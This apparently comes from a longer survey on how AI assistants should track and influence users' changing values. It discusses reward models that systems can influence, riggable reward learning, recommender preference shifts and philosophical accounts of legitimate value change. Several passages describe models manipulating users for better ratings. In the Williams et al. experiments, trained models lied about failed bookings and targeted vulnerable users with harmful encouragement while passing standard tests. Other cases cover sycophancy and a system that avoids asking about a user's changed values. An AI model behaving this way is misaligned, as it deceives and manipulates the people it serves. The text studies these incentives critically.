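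It is unclear whether that was moral change. People who relied on fewer features in later sessions may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should perhaps ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. The participants were members of the public deciding about invented patients, so the results may not apply to doctors or to decisions about one's own life.

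### When to average and when to update

The right way to combine several answers depends on why they differ. Suppose Daniel rates the importance of his career once a year on a six-point scale.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Average | Best estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Durable change | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

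In the first row, his answers scatter around a steady baseline, so averaging cancels much of the scatter. If the errors are independent, the average of six answers has a typical error about 40% as large as that of a single answer. In the second row, the average is 4, a rating he never gave and that doesn't describe him at any age, and including more old answers would make the average worse.

An assistant that doesn't know which row it is dealing with can move its estimate part of the way towards each new answer:

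new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new answer − old estimate)

*k* should be larger when more of the variation is durable. On the rough estimates for the Dutch panel in "How values change with age", the best *k* for yearly questionnaires would be about 0.2. Those estimates also imply that twelve years of lasting change add about half as much squared error to a snapshot as the fluctuation on the day it was taken. For an average adult, then, an old snapshot is unreliable mainly because it was a single measurement, and less because of its age. A snapshot of Daniel at 25 would probably go out of date faster, because young adults change more.

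A fixed *k* works badly when values change suddenly. If the birth of a child changed Daniel's priorities overnight, an estimate with a *k* of 0.2 would have moved only about halfway to his new priorities after three yearly updates. Asking him again soon after the birth, and once more some months later, would show much sooner whether the change had lasted.

Asking the same questions repeatedly can also separate noise from change, if some of the repeats come close together. Hardly anyone's values change in twenty minutes, so if Daniel contradicts himself on 10% of questions within one sitting, that is roughly his level of noise. If his answers a year apart also differ on 10% of questions, there is no sign that his values have changed. If they differ on 30%, and he gives the new answers again at the next sitting, his values have probably changed.

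Repeating the questions won't show why he changed his answers, and it may lead him to rethink or simplify them. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting reasons as well as choices. Someone who had watched a relative wait years for a transplant and someone who had stopped reading past the first line could both start choosing whichever patient had waited longest.

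## When an assistant's actions change the values it is judged by

Asking someone the same questions again can show that their values have changed, but an assistant they use may have helped change them. Suppose an assistant is scored on a user's approval, and its replies affect what the user approves of. It can then raise its score by helping the user more or by making the user easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically and compares eight ways of deciding whose approval should count.

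### A reward function that can change

A dynamic reward Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that makes a series of decisions. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward, a number for how good the step was. The reward function that determines these numbers is normally fixed, but here it depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

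| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The state of the world outside the person's mind, such as the conversation so far |
| θ | The person's cognitive state: everything that affects how they judge an action |
| a | An action, such as a reply |
| T | The probability that action a leads from s and θ to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′ |
| R(s, a, s′; θ) | How highly a person in cognitive state θ rates the step from s to s′ through action a |
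| π | A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions |
| H | The horizon, which is the number of steps that count towards the score |

The assistant can change the person's values, θ, because the transition function T covers θ as well as the state s. The reward function R accepts any θ, so one can work out how a person would rate a step by values they don't hold at the time.

θ includes moods and beliefs as well as values. In practice it covers whatever a system would pick up from the person's feedback at that moment, so the model doesn't separate durable change from fluctuation. A user who marks a reply down because she is tired has a different θ from the one she had that morning.

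Suppose the woman with the job offer talks her decision over with an assistant in two sessions. Under plan A, the assistant answers her questions and doesn't change her values. Under plan B, it keeps bringing up her career. This annoys her slightly at first, but it also makes her more ambitious, so in the second session she loves the career advice, which she would have disliked by her old values.

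| Plan | First session | Second session, by her values at the time | Second session, by her initial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 3 |

B scores higher, 15 to 12, if each session is scored by the values she has at the time, but A scores higher, 12 to 8, if both sessions are scored by her initial values. An assistant that looks only one step ahead also picks A, because A scores 6 on that step and B scores 5.

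Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every set of values the person could come to have. Even if the person's values, θ, were treated as part of the state, someone would still have to decide which values to use to judge each step.

A person's ratings before and after a change are also not enough to determine whether a system should cause it. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Before he believes in them, he rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes in them, he rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and on the couch, to exercise. Her ratings before and after she gets moving are the same as Bob's. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many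 would want it to nudge Diana, but the two problems are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only these ratings can give both answers.

### Influence incentives and side effects

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states the person goes through, compared with a policy of doing nothing. By their definition, a way of scoring policies creates an incentive for influence if every policy with the best possible score influences the person.

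That definition covers two different situations. In the first, the assistant picks a plan only because it changes the woman's values. Plan B is an example, because if the assistant's replies couldn't change her values, B would earn 5 + 3 = 8, less than plan A. In the second, the change is a side effect. Suppose a plan C earns 7 in each session by her initial values, because its advice is better, and also makes her more ambitious. An assistant that serves her initial values would pick C, for a total of 14, even if her values couldn't change.

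Carroll and colleagues deliberately include side effects, since these can be just as harmful. Other researchers use "incentive" only for cases like plan B, where the change itself raises the score. The narrower meaning helps more in finding the cause of a change, because a developer who removed every reward for changing the woman's values would still get plan C.

An influence incentive can arise without anyone intending the influence. The developer may only want satisfied users, and the model need not plan anything. The incentive arises if some replies happen to make users easier to please and training makes those replies more common. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, assistants told to stay neutral still moved people towards personal goals. This could have been a side effect or the result of an incentive in earlier training, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

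### Eight notions of alignment

We need a few more assumptions to compare all eight notions on the same example. Suppose that, with her new values, the woman would rate each session of plan A at 4 and the first session of plan B at 9. Suppose also that plan A counts as doing nothing, and that her values wouldn't have changed without the assistant.

| Notion | What counts | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
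|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her values at each step | 12 | 15 | B |
| Final reward | Her values at the end, applied to every step | 12 | 19 | B |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start, applied to every step | 12 | 8 | A |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had at each step without the assistant | 12 | 8 | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each step, but only for plans that don't influence her | 12 | Not allowed | A |
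| Myopic reward | Her present values, for the next step only | 6 | 5 | A |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the developer considers correct | 12 (old) or 8 (new) | 8 (old) or 19 (new) | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values she could come to have must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing | Allowed | Not allowed | A |

Under most of the notions, plan A is the better choice here, which seems right if plan B is manipulative. But if plan B meant coaxing a reluctant user into exercise that she would come to love, choosing A on the same numbers would seem too cautious.

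**Real-time reward** resembles the objective of recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time, because those systems count each click when it happens. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist lowers such a system's reward by 110 points in the first step, since he rates that step at −100 instead of 10. In every later step, the system gets 90 points more than if it had left him unchanged, so its total reward is higher from the third step on.

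A system can even score higher by influencing someone when all their possible selves object. Suppose a man rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence would put him in a state where he rates the same two things at 25 and 20. He prefers being left alone in both states. But a system that influences him once and then leaves him alone scores 0 + 25 = 25 over two steps, while one that always leaves him alone scores 10. The first system scores higher because its influence makes him rate both options higher. A defender could reply that he is happier in the new state, but this assumes, as Pettigrew's averaging does, that ratings from different selves are comparable.

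**Final reward** is reasonably motivated, since people often judge better with hindsight. But it gives no weight to values the person has lost by the end, so it permits any change in values that the system can complete by then. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. They admit that this stretches the idea of a change in preferences.

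**Initial reward** seems safer, because the system gains nothing by changing a person's values to ones that rate its actions more highly. But it can still trap people in their old values. If Bob believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy content even if he later changes his mind. Regularly updating the system's record of his values might not help, because he would probably ask for more of it at each update.

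The system may also have a reason to keep a person's values from changing. In another example, a person and a robot make soup together, and doing a task makes the person like it more. If the person initially prefers carrying plates, a robot that serves this initial preference will keep them from working with the onions, in case they come to prefer that. Serving someone's initial values can also make them miserable. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial values pushes him into that life and keeps him there, although he rates every further step at −10.

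**Natural shifts reward** counts Bob's change of mind if it would have happened without the system. But the system would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without its influence. This notion also gives the system no reason to help people become better than they would have been on their own. **Constrained real-time reward** protects Derek by forbidding all influence, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves the system with nothing useful to do. **Privileged reward** works if the developer picks the right values, but the other notions were supposed to determine which values are right.

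**Unambiguous desirability** allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may push Taylor towards either career. If several plans pass this test, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. But the rule forbids nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. It also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive. Every self the person could become under some policy has a veto, so a system that could talk people into almost anything would need the consent of almost every imaginable self.

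Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice, and a ninth notion might do better. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an assistant that someone uses every day, since the alternative could be a friend, a search engine or another company's assistant. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose values change without a theory of how to do it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that once a model includes preference change, somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. It adds that systems with little lasting influence may not need such elaborate treatment.

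### Why a short horizon helps only partly

A short horizon removes some, but not all, influence incentives, and an assistant that looks one step ahead picks plan A. A system can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if its training counts only five. Influence also tends to bring losses early and gains later, as it does with Bob, and a short horizon leaves out the gains.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for real-time reward. Suppose a person can have only two sets of values, the change from one to the other is permanent, and chance plays no part. If the system can achieve a higher long-run average rating after the change than without it, it will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough. This is true however much the ratings drop while the system causes the change, because that loss happens once and the gain repeats at every step.

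Other kinds of influence bring an immediate reward but do damage later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that it eventually reduces clicks. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn that making people addicted gets more clicks.

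An assistant may have an incentive to influence people only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing them earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total only if the horizon is 6 to 15 steps long. A developer who tested only very short and very long horizons would miss the problem.

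It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans, because one that makes a single choice at a time can come to act as if it were planning many. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how much longer the user will stay in the session. That depends on which videos come next, and the site regularly retrains the system on data from its own latest recommendations. Each round improves the predictions, which lets the system choose videos that keep users longer. If the predictions are accurate and users' behaviour doesn't shift for other reasons, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session. An assistant that picks each reply by predicting whether the user will renew a subscription could become far-sighted in the same way.

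### Learning processes that a system can rig

So far the system has known what the person values at each step. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that must learn what to aim for while they are already acting. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer from the first parent they ask. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking is easier to do well in.

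A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle what the right goal is, so that the learner's actions can only reveal it. It is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the goal it should expect to end up with:

expected goal = sum over possible histories of (probability of the history under the policy × goal learned from it)

In an unriggable process, this sum is the same for every policy. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents would say.

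| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| "Banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently of each other | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", and the child knows this | Decides the answer | Riggable |

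Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still fail badly. Suppose a chess program is rewarded for winning, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can change its goal so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The odds that it will be rewarded for a white win are still 50:50, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

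A riggable process can make a system act against every goal it might have. Suppose there is an extra one-point penalty for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father earns 1. Yet asking the mother is the worse action by both career standards.

Riggable systems may also avoid learning. In a simulated version, a robot knew that both parents would say "doctor" but hadn't asked either of them. Until it asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the two goals, so it collected the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 points under the mixed reward, but −0.1 under the correct one. An assistant that relies on its record of a user's values could have a similar reason not to ask whether those values have changed, if the honest answer would make its task harder.

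Armstrong and colleagues show that any such process can be made uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what the system would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy, such as never being switched on. For a person whose values change, this is close to the natural shifts notion and has the same weakness. If the woman with the job offer changed her mind because the assistant had pointed out something true and important, her new view would not affect the goal. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. Letting users correct an assistant's idea of their values is desirable, but it gives the assistant a way to influence what it learns.

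### Training language models on user feedback

Training can teach models to influence users when this earns better feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its behaviour, and trained it on them. They repeated this process several times.

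| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful urge | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
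| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but behaved properly with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little or not at all. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying but began steering users away from booking.

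The experiments are good evidence that training will exploit weaknesses in feedback, but weaker evidence about values. Conversations in the therapy and politics settings ended after one reply, so the model couldn't benefit from changing what a user would later want. The booking model benefited from users' ignorance. Only the advice setting resembled plan B, because persuading a user to do something harmful put them in a better mood when they rated the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and didn't see significantly more harm than with one or two, but training was too unstable for this to count against the theory.

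All the users were simulated, and simulated users can behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic than the real users they talk to, but less sycophantic than simulated users. Real users and models also tended to draw each other into more flattery as they talked, while models became less flattering after a simulated user became more flattering. Experiments with simulated users could therefore exaggerate how readily people reward flattery and miss how flattery builds up between a person and a model.

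A similar problem has occurred with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI overruled testers who felt something was slightly off.

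The case is a good example of an unintended incentive, because OpenAI rewarded flattery it did not want. The incentive was to please users, though, and not necessarily to change their values. The problem was not unique to this update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which training on human preferences strengthened some kinds of flattery, perhaps because people favour replies that agree with them.

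OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. If Carroll and colleagues are right about horizons, this should discourage flattery that users get tired of, but it would also reward an assistant more for changing what satisfies users.

### Recommender systems and simulated users

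Simulated recommender systems provide more direct evidence about changing preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, used to represent having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

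The researchers measured unwanted influence by asking how engaging the chosen items would have been for users whose preferences had developed under random recommendations. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences.

The comparison gives a rough way to separate incentives from side effects. A truly short-sighted recommender can't plan to benefit from users' later preferences, so the shift it causes is a side effect. The additional shift under the long-term recommender is what one would expect if it had an incentive to influence users. But the researchers built a theory of preference change into the simulated users, so the result only shows what a recommender would do if people changed in that way. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative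 influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Newer training methods come closer to real-time reward. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues described training on a user's ratings throughout a conversation as a possibility, not as common practice. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulated users that privately react to and rate every reply. Training an assistant on these ratings worked as well as using a separate AI judge and took less than half the computing power. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts whether a user will like, share, save or dislike the next item, and also supplies rewards. Its developers drew on 636 million actions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform.

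Whether these methods give a system an incentive to influence users depends partly on how realistic the simulated users are. If the system's actions never change a simulated user's tastes, training can't reward it for changing them. The more accurately a simulator reproduces how people change, the more a system can learn about changing them to its advantage. Developers have other reasons to want realistic simulators, so they could strengthen this incentive without noticing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole populations, noting that when a system's recommendations shape its later training data, users become more alike and the system serves them less well.

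Neither the feedback experiments nor the recommender simulations involved real users, and OpenAI did not report whether its update changed anyone's values. A randomised trial could test whether training on users' ratings gives an assistant an incentive to influence their values. Developers would train one assistant on ratings from its own users, and another on ratings of the same replies by people who had never used the assistant. If the first assistant's users changed their values in ways that made them rate it more highly, and the second assistant's users did not, the incentive would be the likely cause. If both groups changed equally, the change would more likely be a side effect.

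## Which changes of values are legitimate

An experiment could show that an assistant changed its users' values without showing whether it wronged them. Good teachers and cult leaders both change people's values. A change in a person's values is legitimate if other people, and any assistant the person uses, should respect it as the person's own. Legitimacy usually depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new values are good, just as a government that wins a fair election is legitimate even if it governs badly.

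### Why a criterion seems necessary

The case for having a criterion of legitimacy runs as follows:

1. An assistant should serve its user's values.
2. Those values change.
3. An assistant can't be very useful over a long period without affecting how they change.
4. So if useful assistants are acceptable at all, some influence on values must be acceptable too.

Since brainwashing is clearly not acceptable, developers need some way to tell legitimate changes of values from illegitimate ones. Nora Ammann (2023) makes a similar argument in *Premise one* and the posts that follow it, and calls this difficulty the value change problem. According to the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the problem gives developers a duty to ensure that their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

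The first premise is open to challenge. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, instead of simply satisfying its user's preferences. Such an assistant might try to calm down a user who wants revenge, or refuse to help. But they also say that a good assistant lets a user's values grow in acceptable ways and avoids manipulating them, so someone still needs a criterion for deciding which ways are acceptable.

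More information wouldn't solve the problem either. If someone changes her mind because she learned a fact, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she knew all the facts. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that values can also change through drift, effort or a new way of life, and in those cases the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

The second premise is true but weaker than it sounds, because the lasting changes in the panel studies were mostly modest. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral reasoning and to ignore the effects of inattention and bias. To do that, an assistant must judge whether a user's values really changed and, separately, whether the change was legitimate. Even if it knew for certain that the change was permanent, it would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate.

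For the third premise, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that any system that learns people's preferences also changes them. What the system learns affects how it treats people, which affects what they do and, in turn, what they come to prefer. *Constructive Alignment* adds that every design makes some actions easier and others harder, so no system is neutral. This is convincing for narrow preferences, such as a taste in music, but less so for broad values, because nobody has shown that ordinary use of an assistant changes those for long. However, the argument still holds if an assistant changes values only indirectly. If it helps a woman find a job abroad, and life abroad then changes her values, the assistant has affected them however neutral its advice was. To rule out every such effect, a developer would have to withhold a great deal of help.

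Even if all three premises hold, people may not be able to write down a rule that separates acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. They judge their friends' influence without one. A rule would also need more information than how a person rates things before and after a change. In Carroll and colleagues' examples of Bob and Diana, the ratings are identical, but most people judge the two cases differently. The missing information could come from the person's own view of the change and from how the change came about.

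### Consent beforehand

A developer could first ask people whether they consent to a change in their values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of wish they could state in reply. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences should be, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences should change. The smoker might welcome a course on resisting cravings but object to secret hypnosis, even if both would cure him, so full consent would cover both the result and the method.

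People rarely know enough beforehand to consent to how their values will change. If Paul is right about parenthood, a couple can agree to have a child, but they can't give informed consent to whatever they will care about afterwards. If legitimacy required informed consent, hardly any parent's change of values would be legitimate.

Consent to each small step doesn't amount to consent to the whole journey. Suppose the woman with the job offer gives her career 50% of the weight in her decisions, and at any time she would accept a change of up to 5 percentage points a month. If her assistant raises the figure by 5 points every month, she consents to each step, and after eight months her career counts for 90%. At the start she would have refused anything above 70%. *Constructive Alignment* proposes two limits that would together prevent this:

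each shift ≤ δ

sum of all shifts ≤ B

With δ at 5 points and B at 20, the assistant would have to stop after four months. But the limits apply equally to welcome and unwelcome changes, so a student whose tutor taught her to love mathematics would reach them too. The paper suggests comparing the system's influence in education with that of a human tutor. This is reasonable, but it assumes we already know how much influence a tutor should be allowed to have.

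### Approval afterwards

Asking people after their values have changed avoids the problem of ignorance, because by then they know what their new values are like. But it creates a worse problem, because the change itself may have produced their approval, which then can't show that the change was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a woman called Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

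One of the limits in *Constructive Alignment* is open to this objection. It permits a policy only if the person, judging by the preferences they end up with, is not too dissatisfied with how things went. Alice's assistant would easily meet this limit. But the paper also limits total influence, and the assistant might exceed that limit.

Users' ratings of real conversations may show the same effect. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a higher share of positive ratings than average when they had come to believe something false that the AI had confirmed, but a much lower share when they had acted or made judgements against their own values. However, the researchers recognised many of the cases involving values by the users' regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. People who hold a false belief usually don't know it is false, so they have no reason to regret it.

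This makes regret better evidence that a change was illegitimate than satisfaction is that it was legitimate. Regret isn't decisive either. A man who loses his faith after years of honest reading may wish he had never opened the books, even though nobody manipulated him.

### Adapting to deprivation

Approval can also come from having no alternative. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a lack of options produced it without the person noticing. He distinguishes this from character planning, which is deliberately learning to want what is available. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it disappears when the options return. If the fox would want the grapes again as soon as someone lowered the branch, its change of mind didn't come from learning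 something about the grapes.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development*. Nussbaum met women in a dry region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to question their situation, they had apparently felt no anger about this. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a society treats them justly, and proposes judging a society instead by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health.

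In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader warns against treating people whose preferences have adapted to bad conditions as unable to think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband and sons have enough may be reasoning well about bad options. Khader therefore counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Outsiders who suspect such a preference should discuss it with the person before trying to change it.

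A user of an assistant could be in a similar position. Suppose a man who can't afford a therapist says he prefers talking to a chatbot. If he would change his mind as soon as he could pay for therapy, his approval of the chatbot reflects his budget more than his values. But to identify adaptive preferences, an assistant would need a view of what people need in order to live well, and asking about legitimacy was meant to avoid judging the values themselves. A nun who has given up her possessions and a woman who never had any may be equally content with very little. An assistant too quick to see deprivation would dismiss the nun's contentment along with the woman's.

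### Approval on reflection

Perhaps approval should count only if the person would still give it after careful thought, with full information and no pressure. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses this as a standard for persuasion by AI, under which people should reach conclusions they would authentically endorse as their own. Alice might withdraw her approval if she learned why her assistant had been so soothing. But an assistant can only estimate what its user would endorse, and the paper warns that acting on a poor estimate could undermine the user autonomy that the standard was meant to protect.

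Reflection can also lead the same person to different conclusions, as in Daniel's two conversations about family and career. Somebody also has to decide what counts as good reflection. Franklin and colleagues observe that the usual conditions, such as calm and plenty of time, are a matter of preference. Some people feel they see most clearly what matters to them when they are deeply moved.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose a woman has three values and asks whether the first is worth having. If she uses all three to decide, she relies partly on the value she is questioning. If she sets it aside, she learns only what someone with only the other two values ought to care about, and she isn't that person. She can still check whether her three values fit together, but concluding that she ought to drop one doesn't by itself make her stop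 holding it.

Reflection is therefore most useful when a change has affected only a few of a person's values, because the person can use the others to judge it. If an influence has reshaped all of them, the person has no unaffected values left to judge it by.

### How the change came about

Many philosophers look at a person's history instead, because present approval is easy to produce. In *Autonomous Agents*, Alfred Mele imagines two gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard, a priority she developed for herself over many years. Beth has other interests and works less, until her dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Afterwards, both women approve of their values wholeheartedly, so any test that considers only their present state must treat them alike. Mele argues that Beth's new values are not her own, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her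 mental life and she can't easily get rid of the values it gave her.

John Christman's *The Politics of Persons* gives more weight to how people see their own history. On his account, a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it, provided that nothing has distorted her reflection. Beth might feel violated when she heard what the dean had done, or she might be grateful because she now loves her work. If she were grateful, Christman would have to show that the brainwashing had distorted her reflection to reach the same verdict as Mele, whose account gives her gratitude no weight.

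These theories leave open which features of a history matter. One candidate is whether the change came through reasons. Franklin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. His view explains what is wrong with brainwashing, but it may also rule out changes that seem legitimate. Parents don't come to love a newborn by weighing arguments. An antidepressant can change what someone cares about by altering their brain chemistry, yet few people would object if the patient chose to take it and was glad of the result. Here, consent seems to make up for the lack of reasons.

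The criterion also permits too much. Suppose there are three good arguments for staying in a job and three for leaving. An assistant that presents just one set gives its user only sound reasons, but it still determines what the user decides.

A ban on deception would apply to an assistant that favoured one side while claiming to have presented both, but not to one that made no such claim, or one whose developers didn't know that it favoured a side.

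Awareness of the influence doesn't seem to be a reliable test either. Franklin and colleagues describe the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats secrecy only as a common feature of manipulation, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) holds that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. The experiments with biased writing assistants support this, since warnings didn't reduce the effect on people's attitudes. Some unnoticed influences also seem acceptable, as when a woman becomes more patient after years of living with a patient husband, without either of them noticing.

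If people can undo a change in their values, they can correct mistakes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists reversibility alongside disclosure, a way to contest the influence, and endorsement on reflection, as requirements that should become stricter the more powerfully a system shapes preferences. That seems sensible, since it would be unreasonable to demand as much of a playlist as of an AI companion. But the fable of the grapes suggests that reversibility can also count against a change. The fox who scorns the grapes he can't reach would want them again if the branch came down, whereas someone who has learned to read critically can't simply go back to trusting horoscopes. People may instead need the ability to reconsider their values, which they can keep even if they can't return to their old ones.

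### Pursuing values one does not yet grasp

Some of the changes people are proudest of don't fit any of these tests neatly. Callard calls working to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully understand "aspiration". A student who finds classical music dull may suspect that she is missing something, so she keeps going to concerts and trying to hear what other people hear. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls her reason for going "proleptic", meaning that she has it even though she knows her grasp of the value is defective.

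Callard introduces aspiration to solve a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values someone already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to all along. If it doesn't, the change seems to have just happened to her. Either way, she hasn't changed her own values. Callard replies that an aspirant takes her standards from the person she is trying to become, whom she understands a little better at each stage. The music student can tell that she hasn't yet found what she is looking for, even though she can't say exactly what it is.

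If this is right, a change of values can be legitimate without informed consent or endorsement beforehand. The student's change is about as legitimate as any could be, even though she can't give informed consent to loving music in a way she doesn't yet understand, and the concerts may be a waste of time by her present values.

Aspirants often need help, and Callard distinguishes this help from medical treatment. A patient knows she wants a cure and can leave the rest to her doctor, but an aspirant can't be sure she wants the value until she has it, and she has to do the learning herself. A good teacher therefore gradually withdraws support, as a parent does with a child learning to ride a bicycle. An AI assistant could give this kind of help too, but not if it made its user more dependent each month.

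But aspiration doesn't guarantee that a change of values is legitimate. A recruit to a cult may also start with a vague sense of something important, look up to the older members and work hard to see the world as they do. Callard explains how someone can be responsible for a change in their own values, but to tell whether other people are exploiting that person's effort, we need to know more about how those people behave.

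Ammann tries to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes of values by asking how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. In Ammann's example, one man sets out to appreciate jazz because he suspects there is something to it. A woman comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. A third person gets hooked on jazz because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it. Ammann considers the first change largely legitimate and the second largely illegitimate. The third is harder to classify because nobody forced the viewer to watch, but the commercial interests of the company running the system shaped what they saw, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder to stop.

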